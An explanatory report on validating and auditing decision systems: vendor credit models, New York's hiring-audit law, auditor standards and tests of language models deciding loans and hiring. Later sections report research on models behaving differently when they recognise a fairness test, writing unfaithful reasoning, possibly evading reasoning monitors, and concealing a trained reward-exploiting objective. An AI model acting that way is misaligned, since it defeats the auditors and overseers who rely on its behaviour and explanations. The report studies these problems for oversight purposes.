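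### When the vendor withholds the workings

Many lenders buy their models, and vendors often treat the code, training data and methods as trade secrets. Supervisors differ on what a bank should do in that case. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, while Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to be based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and does not allow a firm to consider a vendor's model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it.

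SR 26-2 acknowledges that vendors may hold information back, but asks banks to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing its output with outcomes. OSFI makes no allowance for vendors who refuse to share documentation, and expects the institution to obtain what it needs. OSFI also refused institutions' request for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after putting them into use, though an institution may have a policy that permits limited and specific uses before validation is complete.

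Comparing predictions with outcomes is the fallback least affected by secrecy about the model's workings, because the calculation for the 1,000 loans needs only the scores and the defaults. However, the bank must wait a year or more for the outcomes, and it is already lending during that time. The bank can run sensitivity tests immediately if the vendor lets it submit made-up applications, but it cannot test every combination of inputs. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million combinations, and a vendor may charge for each query.

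A benchmark is also quick to build, but comparing the model with it can be misleading. If the vendor's training data included the bank's own past loans, perhaps through a credit agency, the model may do well on those loans because it was trained on their outcomes. The bank should therefore test it on loans made after training ended, which requires the vendor to disclose that date. A bank can rerun stored applications every month to check its own documentation, and this would also reveal unannounced updates to the model.

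US agencies have proposed guidance on outside suppliers that could make it easier for banks to accept such gaps, with comments due by 16 November 2026. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, a bank could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or where the bank has few alternatives. A bank that depends on one credit agency's score might well be in that position, but accepting the risk would not show whether the score was accurate for its own customers.

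A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so a validator should be involved in the purchase. The validator can ask for the training dates, notice of updates, permission to run test applications, and results for borrowers like the bank's own. If the validation file for a purchased model is mostly the vendor's test report, the bank probably asked for these things too late or never asked.

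## Auditing from outside

A vendor that refuses to show a bank its model may offer an independent auditor's report instead. The auditor and the client agree on the criteria and scope. The auditor collects evidence, tests the client's claims against it and reports the result. Companies also have internal auditors, but as Verma and colleagues point out, outsiders do not regard them as independent and rarely see their findings. An outside auditor has more credibility but starts with less knowledge of the system, and usually sees only what the client agrees to show.

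People can audit a system without being able to explain it. Anyone with the records can count how many men and women a hiring tool selected, even if nobody knows how it ranks applicants. But an auditor with only those records can say very little about the tool's logic.

### What each kind of access allows

Suppose an employer uses software that scores job applications, and an auditor wants to know whether it works properly and treats applicants fairly.

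| What the auditor gets | Questions it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past results | How often did the tool select people from each group? | Why it selected them |
| Permission to submit test applications | Does the score change if only the postcode changes? | The effect of combinations nobody tried |
| Documents | What does the company claim, and who approved the tool? | Whether the claims are true |
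| Training and test data | Whose applications did the developers use, and what counted as a good employee? | How the finished tool uses this information |
| Code and model | Which features does the tool use, and is the live version the documented one? | What recruiters do with the score |
| Interviews with staff | What happens when a recruiter disagrees with the score? | Whatever staff do not know or will not admit |

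Extensive access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. An auditor who has studied the code but has not spoken to any recruiters may approve a sound model whose scores the recruiters ignore. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error", which means drawing conclusions about a whole system after examining only one part. Auditors also need statistics to analyse past results, software engineering to review code, and enough knowledge of recruitment to notice when an interview answer contradicts the documents.

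Outsiders can still learn a lot from results alone. Verma and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica examined it without having its code and reported bias against defendants of colour. The developer replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure of bias, a dispute that more records of the same kind could not have settled.

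If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The auditor would then report the claim as unsupported rather than omit it. This only works if the auditor is independent enough to risk annoying the client.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes it as the most developed legal requirement for AI audits. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates or assess staff for promotion must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. Penalties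 can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The city's rules narrow the law to cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as the interview therefore does not need an audit, and in practice the employer is the first to judge how much weight the score gets.

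For tools that select or reject people, the auditor has to calculate two figures for each sex, race and ethnicity category:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 24 of 80 in group B. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so group B's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool had selected two more people from group B, its rate would be 26 ÷ 80 = 0.325 and its impact ratio would be 0.81.

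US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, as a sign of possible discrimination. Two applicants are enough to move this employer across that line. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes 0.75 may keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the ratio leaves open

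A ratio of 0.75 may be due to chance, like the default rate of the bank's 50 self-employed borrowers. If both groups were equally likely to be selected, a gap of at least 10 percentage points would still occur about one time in six with groups of this size, so a reader needs the group sizes as well as the ratio.

The gap may also be due to who applied for what. Suppose the employer used the tool for two jobs:

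| Job | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 30 of 60 selected (50%) | 8 of 16 selected (50%) |
| Office | 10 of 40 selected (25%) | 16 of 64 selected (25%) |
| Both jobs | 40 of 100 selected (40%) | 24 of 80 selected (30%) |

For each job, the tool selected the same share of both groups. The overall ratio is 0.75 only because most of group B applied for the office job, which was harder to get. The overall ratio can also look acceptable even when there is a large gap in one job. To detect either case, the auditor needs the results for each job and has to think to ask for them.

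Even a ratio calculated separately for each job reveals almost nothing about the tool's logic. It does not show which features the tool uses, whether they are relevant to the job, or whether the people selected turn out to be good employees. A tool that ignored the applications and drew names at random would tend to have ratios close to 1, so a useless tool can get an excellent result. A rejected candidate also cannot learn from the ratio why she was rejected.

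For tools that give a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 50 above the median. The ratio of their shares is 1, which indicates parity. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to group A and the employer interviews only those 20 people, nobody from group B gets an interview. The median is therefore a poor threshold for any employer that interviews far fewer than half of its applicants, as most employers probably do.

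The rules also do not make clear what the auditor should measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they require data from past use but do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it. Suppose the tool recommended 24 people from group B and the recruiters rejected half of them. An audit of the tool would count 24, and an audit of the whole process would count 12. With group A's figure still at 40, the ratio would be 0.75 in the first audit and 0.375 in the second, and both auditors could claim to have followed the rules.

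Auditors with permission to run the tool could do more. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking individual decisions for bias as well as reporting group ratios. The method uses protected characteristics such as race, so the employer must keep that information from the part of the system that scores candidates. It sends suspicious decisions to a person instead of changing them automatically, because a faulty detector could harm the candidates it is meant to protect. New York's minimum audit does not require any of these measures.

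The work that auditors do under the law varies a lot. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), the auditing firm Eticas.ai describes its software for the required calculation, a "lite" version of its main product. The firm says the software costs a fraction of what a manual audit does, which is plausible because the calculation is mostly division. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), also by auditors who work under the law, adds criteria for how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks, on the grounds that mathematical measures of bias are not enough. A candidate who reads on two employers' websites that each tool has had an "independent bias audit" might not realise how different the audits were.

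### Who complied, and who checked

Few employers published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only 19 in the law's first six months, and the known total was still 116 by early November 2024. These counts are weak evidence of lawbreaking, though they look very low for a city with so many employers. An employer without a published audit may be ignoring the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the narrow definition. An outsider cannot tell which from the employer's website.

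The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a report concluding that the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

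According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 17 problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and so benefits if companies worry about enforcement. The problems remain potential violations. The department refused to commit to investigating all of them, so the true number could be lower, or higher if the Comptroller's staff also missed some.

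The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for investigations and an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. Either might have helped, but according to DLA Piper, the department used neither when judging whether companies had broken the law.

This suggests that the failure was mainly procedural. The department could have opened its own workbook or phoned another office without hiring anyone, and a careful reader with a checklist could have found some of the problems, such as results that an employer had not posted properly. The Comptroller's staff found their 17 problems even though they lacked the department's powers to demand information from employers.

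Lack of skill probably played a part, though. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged its limited technical capability. Faults in data and methods are harder to spot than a missing web page, and reviewers who don't recognise a fault have no reason to ask an expert about it, so leaving consultation to their judgement works badly when they are not specialists. To separate the effects of procedure and skill, the department could have the same staff review the 32 companies again using the workbook, then ask the technology office to review them too. Any new problems the staff found would point to procedure, and any that only the technology office found would point to skill.

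The complaints system had also failed. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt describe a caller who was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. Candidates whom an employer never told about a tool also don't know that there is anything to complain about. The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this means little given how it had looked for evidence.

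The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and 1 in part. It promised to consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. These measures would give it access to staff and software, whereas it had previously relied mostly on published documents. But it declined to study why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. It said it relies on complaints because its resources are limited.

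WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The new division could supply some of the missing skill if the people who review bias audits use it. The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports that another audit by the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools.

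According to National Law Review, a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 draws on New York's Local Law 144 but requires employers to notify candidates and staff instead of commissioning bias audits. This saves employers the cost of an audit and saves the state from having to judge its quality, but nobody outside the company has to check the tool.

### Standards for the auditors

A regulator that cannot easily recognise a bad audit can at least require auditors to be qualified. Three recent documents propose definitions of a qualified auditor, but for different kinds of audit.

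ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, applies to firms that certify companies under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies (ISO, 2025). These firms certify a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. If a company sells hiring software, the certifier might check that it has a procedure for testing for bias, has made someone responsible for it and keeps records of the tests. The company could pass these checks even if its software assesses applicants badly.

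AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, and evaluators adopt it voluntarily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as a checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI. Several contributors to their paper would gain from more demand for such evaluations, because they work for organisations that carry them out.

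| | Knowledge | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | General and specific technical competence, with proof of knowledge and experience | Rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest | A clause on access to the client's documentation |
| AEF-1 | Outside its stated aims | Payment that does not depend on the result; disclosure of conflicts of interest | The AI system, data and documentation, but not the source code, the development process or the staff |
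| AI Assurance Levels | Deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance | Stricter at each level; from the third level, the audited company may not pay the auditor | From test access at the first level to almost everything at the fourth |

ISO/IEC 42006 has the most detailed rules on competence. The contents list published by ISO shows separate clauses on general technical competence, specific technical competence and the use of outside experts, and a binding annex on how long an audit must take. The annex matters because even a qualified auditor will miss things if given only one day. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, says specific criteria are needed because the certification market is new.

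National accreditation bodies check that certifiers meet these requirements. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, has completed a pilot programme, and India's, NABCB, has added the standard to its checklist for reviewing certifiers' documents, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier notes on the checklist where its documents address each requirement, and assessors review the answers. At this stage, the accreditation body is reading the documents of a certifier whose job is to check another organisation's procedures, and none of the three has to run the hiring tool.

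The assurance levels are more demanding about evidence. Brundage and colleagues estimate their costs roughly and with "very high uncertainty":

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditors see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test access to the system, written statements, some interviews | Gaps between the documents and actual practice |
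| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff from several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Deception that involves collusion or tampered monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

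The difference between the first two levels is the most useful part of this scheme for ordinary decision systems. At level 1, the auditors largely take the company's word for how its system works. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one in use. An auditor could do both for a hiring tool for much less money than for an advanced AI system, because the tool is smaller and the possible harm more limited. The minimum audit under Local Law 144 doesn't reach even level 1, since it requires only past results and the candidates' sex, race and ethnicity. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible.

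They are also stricter about how long an audit remains valid, and want a finding to lapse when the conditions behind it change, for example when the company replaces the model. In New York, an audit is good for a year, so an employer could publish an acceptable ratio in January, install a retrained version in February and keep figures for a tool it no longer uses on its website until the following January.

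Financial independence is the hardest kind to regulate. AEF-1 bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants the client's business next year still has a reason to be lenient. Under the rules of other professions, a client counts as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of the most advanced AI could stay below these limits, because they have so few potential clients. Auditors of hiring tools have many more, so they could meet such a limit more easily. Brundage and colleagues also call for an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. The Comptroller's review of 32 companies did something similar for New York's bias audits, but only once, and only because the office was investigating the city department.

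There is little evidence about which of these requirements makes audits better. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few resources for evaluating AI come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice, and that few cover both how a company built a system and what the system does. ISO/IEC 42006 is mainly about how the system was built, and Local Law 144 is mainly about what it does.

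Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of the three schemes tests whether the people responsible for a system understand it, although interviews might reveal that they do not. Meeting the requirements also does not prove that an auditor will find faults. An employer or regulator could measure this with the planted-fault test that a bank can use on its own analysts. It would give each candidate auditor a copy of a hiring tool with, say, eight known errors, including a duplicated feature, a wrong cut-off and a results table that combines two jobs. If one accredited firm found six errors and another found one, those results would be a better basis for choosing between them than their certificates.

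## Language models and agents as decision makers

An auditor who has the code of an ordinary hiring tool can list the features it uses, but no such list exists when a language model ranks the applicants. The model receives text, which may include a written policy and some past cases, and anything in that text can affect the ranking.

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much past cases affect language models' decisions on refunds and similar claims. Each model received a policy, a request and three similar cases with their recorded decisions. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game because an update had removed its online co-operative mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the request in all six tries when the three past cases were labelled DENY, and approved it in all six when the same cases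 were labelled APPROVE.

Across 65 borderline requests under nine policies, switching the labels on past cases raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points. The researchers chose requests on which the model's decisions already varied, so the effect would probably be much smaller in clear cases. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without labels, the approval rate was 26 percentage points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker by comparison. If a bank's system retrieves similar past applications, they can therefore change the decision in a close case, even though they contain nothing about the applicant.

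### Different answers from run to run and version to version

The same file can also produce different results. Most providers offer a setting called temperature, and when it is set to zero, the model picks the most likely next word instead of drawing one at random. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a temperature of zero to test 14 models for racial bias on 24,024 paired job postings each. They assumed that each decision would be the same on every run, which is slightly optimistic. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two older OpenAI models that graded other systems' answers changed their verdicts on repeat runs 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at zero, compared with 13% to 14% at a temperature of one.

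A language model's decisions are probably least stable in close cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words shift a little between runs. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. If a loan system answers "approve" or "refuse", an applicant for whom the probability of "approve" is between 0.2 and 0.8 might get a different answer on a different run. A bank would normally send such applicants to a loan officer.

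Agents and chains of models have more steps at which a result can change. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a single query in a company's system often passes through several model calls, such as a safety check, a classification and the answer. If each of five calls repeats its result 98% of the time, and the changes are independent, all five results repeat only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The final decision may still be the same. But when it differs, a tester who has only the final output cannot tell which step caused the change, so the bank needs a log of every step.

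According to *AI Assurance*, a model version lasts 12 to 18 months after general release, and providers sometimes update hosted models without saying what they changed. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but their test was small and random variation could also explain the result.

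The short lifetimes of model versions weaken the validator's best tool, comparing predictions with outcomes. By the time a bank has a year of loan results, the provider may be about to retire the version that made the predictions. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so US banks also have to design their own substitute.

One such substitute is a fixed set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning it whenever the provider, the model version, the instructions, the search method or the underlying documents change. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure of the difference between two versions:

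D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

where *g(x)* is the outcome for case *x*. Suppose 40 of 1,000 stored applications get a different outcome from the new version, so *D* is 4%. The approval rate may not have moved at all, if 20 applications went each way. And if the old version disagrees with itself on 25 applications when the bank runs it twice, much of the 4% is noise. *D* also does not show which version was right, so a lending specialist has to read the 40 files.

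### Changing one fact in a case file

A validator can find out what influences a language model by changing one fact in each case file and comparing the decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of seven models that decided on loans, job interviews and university places. An AI system read 30 files per task and suggested characteristics that might matter. For each characteristic, it wrote one version of the file that added it and one that removed it. A second check discarded 42% of the suggestions, mostly to avoid pairs that also differed in other ways. The researchers tested the remaining characteristics on up to 2,500 loan applications, 1,336 résumés or 1,500 student applications.

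In one loan test, the paired files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 loans in 2,500. The researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the decisions that changed:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of changes in each direction. The significance level they report corresponds to a *z* of about 4.9, which implies that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 220 one way and 130 the other. So 14% of applicants would have got a different answer, although the approval rates differed by less than 4 points. Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with religion, because each version got only one response and the model might have changed its answer anyway. Submitting each file twice without changes would show how many.

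*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured differences between groups separately from inconsistency across rewordings of the same complaint. Two language models rewrote 1,000 real complaints from US financial customers in 36 styles representing different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether each customer should get money. Groups differed by no more than half a percentage point in how often they were awarded money. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, depending on the system, which an audit of group gaps alone would have missed.

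When Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style beforehand, the gaps in GPT-4o-mini's decisions by education and social position fell by about 90%, but individual decisions did not become more stable.

Testers also have to think of the right facts to change. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) found that, across 11 models, demographic details reversed 2.2% of decisions, the framing of the case reversed 5.0%, and signs of authority reversed 5.8% overall and 22.6% in finance cases. An audit that varies only applicants' names, as many bias audits do, would measure only the smallest of these effects.

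Another problem is that models often recognise when they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. When asked to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always returned a tie. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A tie under those conditions shows very little about how a model treats ordinary applications.

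Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. They found no reliable racial difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons. To check whether their method could have found one, they tested it on planted biases. It recovered a large bias almost exactly but did not reliably recover the small ones that researchers argue about. An applicant's position in the list had an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic effect.

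The only access these tests require is permission to submit files. They also need a programmer who understands paired statistics and someone who knows the business well enough to suggest facts worth changing and reject implausible files. Arcuschin and colleagues give the example of an applicant with a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation, a combination that is possible but unusual enough to affect the result by itself. Their method found 34 of the 40 secret biases they planted in a model, but in ordinary use it cannot find a bias unless the software or a person has selected it for testing.

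### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A loan officer can read this text without programming but may not learn the system's logic from it, because it can omit factors that affected the decision. In the religion test, Claude Sonnet 4 cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of files, it treated the same debt as an insurmountable problem in the first and as acceptable in the second. An officer who read only one of the two texts would have found nothing wrong with it.

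Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can fail, each of which needs a different test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and the text justifies it afterwards | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions the cue |
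| The model needs the text to reach its answer, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove steps, and check whether the answer gets worse as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and check whether performance drops |

Early results with the first kind of test were poor. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the rate at which reasoning models disclosed hints they had used was usually below 20%. The same paper cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 models with downloadable weights, which found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9% and found that training method mattered more than model size. The two studies used different models and tests, so the higher figures do not prove that models improved. A long rationale is not reassuring either,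 because Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, according to *Lie to Me* (2026).

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a more practical question, namely whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They used 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Other language models played the observers and made predictions with and without the explanation. The score is

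(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where *A₀* is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and *A₁* their accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, for example, the explanation has removed 28% of the errors.

The actual scores ran from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained real information. A model's explanation of its own answer was slightly more useful than one from a different model that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning every observer who read them predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

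It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what change to the input would alter their prediction, and then made the change. The share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in two families of open models but not among the leading commercial models, so size may matter only up to a certain level of ability.

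Developers' own reports do not settle the question either. Davies and Bearman reviewed those published up to mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Anthropic's internal scores showed that unfaithful reasoning was less common in more powerful models but persisted. Google DeepMind did not systematically report on faithfulness. No company published results for all three kinds of failure, and their tests differ too much to rank the companies. OpenAI also warns that its Astra models could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions.

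A model may be able to make routine decisions without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested models on over 30,000 questions and prevented them from writing anything before the answer. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes, and the task length at which leading models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every year. Many loan applications take a clerk no more than three minutes. If a model can reach a decision without written reasoning, any reasoning it does write is weaker evidence of how it reached that decision.

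A bank may not see the original reasoning. Developers are reluctant to share it, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. A bank that gets the text should treat it as a lead for further tests. If the applicant's debt is the stated reason for a refusal, the validator can lower the debt and see whether the answer changes. This requires the same skills as the one-fact tests. Someone who knows only lending can read the text, but reading alone doesn't show when it is wrong.

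### Examining the model's internals

Researchers who have a copy of the model can record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, look for patterns that correspond to concepts, and alter those patterns to see the effect. This method examines the model's internal computation, whereas feature attribution works from inputs and outputs.

Tracing how a language model reached a particular answer is slow. In March 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* did this for one of the company's models and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Anthropic said at the time that a single trace took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. A loan file is much longer, but even at three hours each, 10,000 applications would occupy about 18 specialists for a year, and at the 2025 success rate most would remain unexplained.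 Tools have probably improved since then, but examining every decision this way still looks unrealistic, though a bank might do it for a handful of disputed cases.

Examining a model's internals can still reveal things that output tests miss. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's open model Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. Approval rates were the same, but inside the model the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer. When the economists amplified that difference and added it back at certain middle layers, they could reverse nearly all of the affected decisions, though mainly in one direction.

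The economists conclude that the model suppresses the information instead of discarding it, so new instructions or a little further training could bring the bias out, and they demonstrated both. The reversals are weaker evidence, because the economists multiplied the average difference by up to 40, which would not happen in normal use. They also failed to trace the difference to specific features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more readable components. A bank with this finding would know to repeat its bias tests after every change to the instructions, but would not know which part of the model to repair.

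Anthropic tested how much different kinds of access help auditors in another 2025 exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It trained a model to do whatever the automated raters used in AI training supposedly reward, even when the raters are wrong, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only submit prompts and read the answers, did not.

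Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps. The successful teams also searched the training data and tried to elicit revealing behaviour from the model, so the result does not show that they succeeded because they examined its internals. But a bank that rents a model from a provider has only the kind of access the fourth team had. Even with an open model, it would need machine learning researchers trained in this kind of analysis, and few validation departments employ them. Most organisations will have to rely mainly on tests that change facts in case files.

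### Testing whether the staff understand their own system

AI also writes much of the software around these models. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code. If a bank's engineers use the same tools, the person who approved the rule for blank income fields may never have read it closely enough to explain it to a validator.

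In October 2026 Bodkin's group proposed "comprehension audits" for companies that develop advanced AI. The auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a software component, and study it before telling the people responsible which work they chose. They then hold a meeting similar to an oral examination, with too little notice for anyone to learn the material first. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. No one has to know everything, as long as someone in the team can answer each important question.

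The depth of understanding they must show depends on the subject. The questions in the right-hand column are invented, for a bank that uses a language model to assess loans:

| Depth | Subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions | What happens if the search finds no similar past applications? |
| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Why did approvals of self-employed applicants fall after the last update? |
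| Limited | Model internals and root causes of model behaviour | Why does the model react to a formal writing style? (Staff need not know) |

The standard in the last row is sensible, since everybody would fail a stricter one. But it also lets a team pass without knowing why its model refuses anyone. The audit tests whether people understand what they built around the model and how they tested it.

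Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, and one critical gap is enough for a fail. The company must then pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. A department that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. The results should not affect anyone's performance review, because staff who fear for their jobs would have a reason to hide what they don't know.

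A company cannot examine everything, so the auditors take a sample. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25%, auditing 17 randomly chosen changes gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the rate is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. A bank that makes only a few dozen changes a year would do better to audit the changes that could do the most harm.

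Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that yet makes passing such a test a condition of continuing work, so there is little evidence on whether teams that pass build better systems. People can also fully understand a badly designed system.

### Twice the output, and no more reversals

A company might reasonably ask whether all this understanding is necessary. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. They reached the target after ten months. The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and neither did the share of quick fixes after AI-written changes, so these measures give no sign that the developers understood their code less.

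The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Reversals per developer rose by about 40%, and the share stayed flat only because total output rose faster. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reversing it. The company makes customer-support software, where users may soon notice a fault, but a wrong rule for blank income fields could lead a lender to refuse good borrowers for years without any visible malfunction.

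The period was also short, because the company attributed hardly any changes to AI before June 2025 and the data end in April 2026. An error that shows up only in a full year of loan defaults would not yet have appeared.

Meanwhile, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes as before. Comprehension audits are meant to detect these conditions. The company measured success by the number of changes it accepted, which did not reveal them.

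### AI reviewers, and who checks them

The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from 19% to 84% of changes. This is probably better than no review. AI can also do some of the work described in earlier sections at a scale that people cannot, such as comparing documentation with code, reading every log entry and suggesting facts to vary in a case file.

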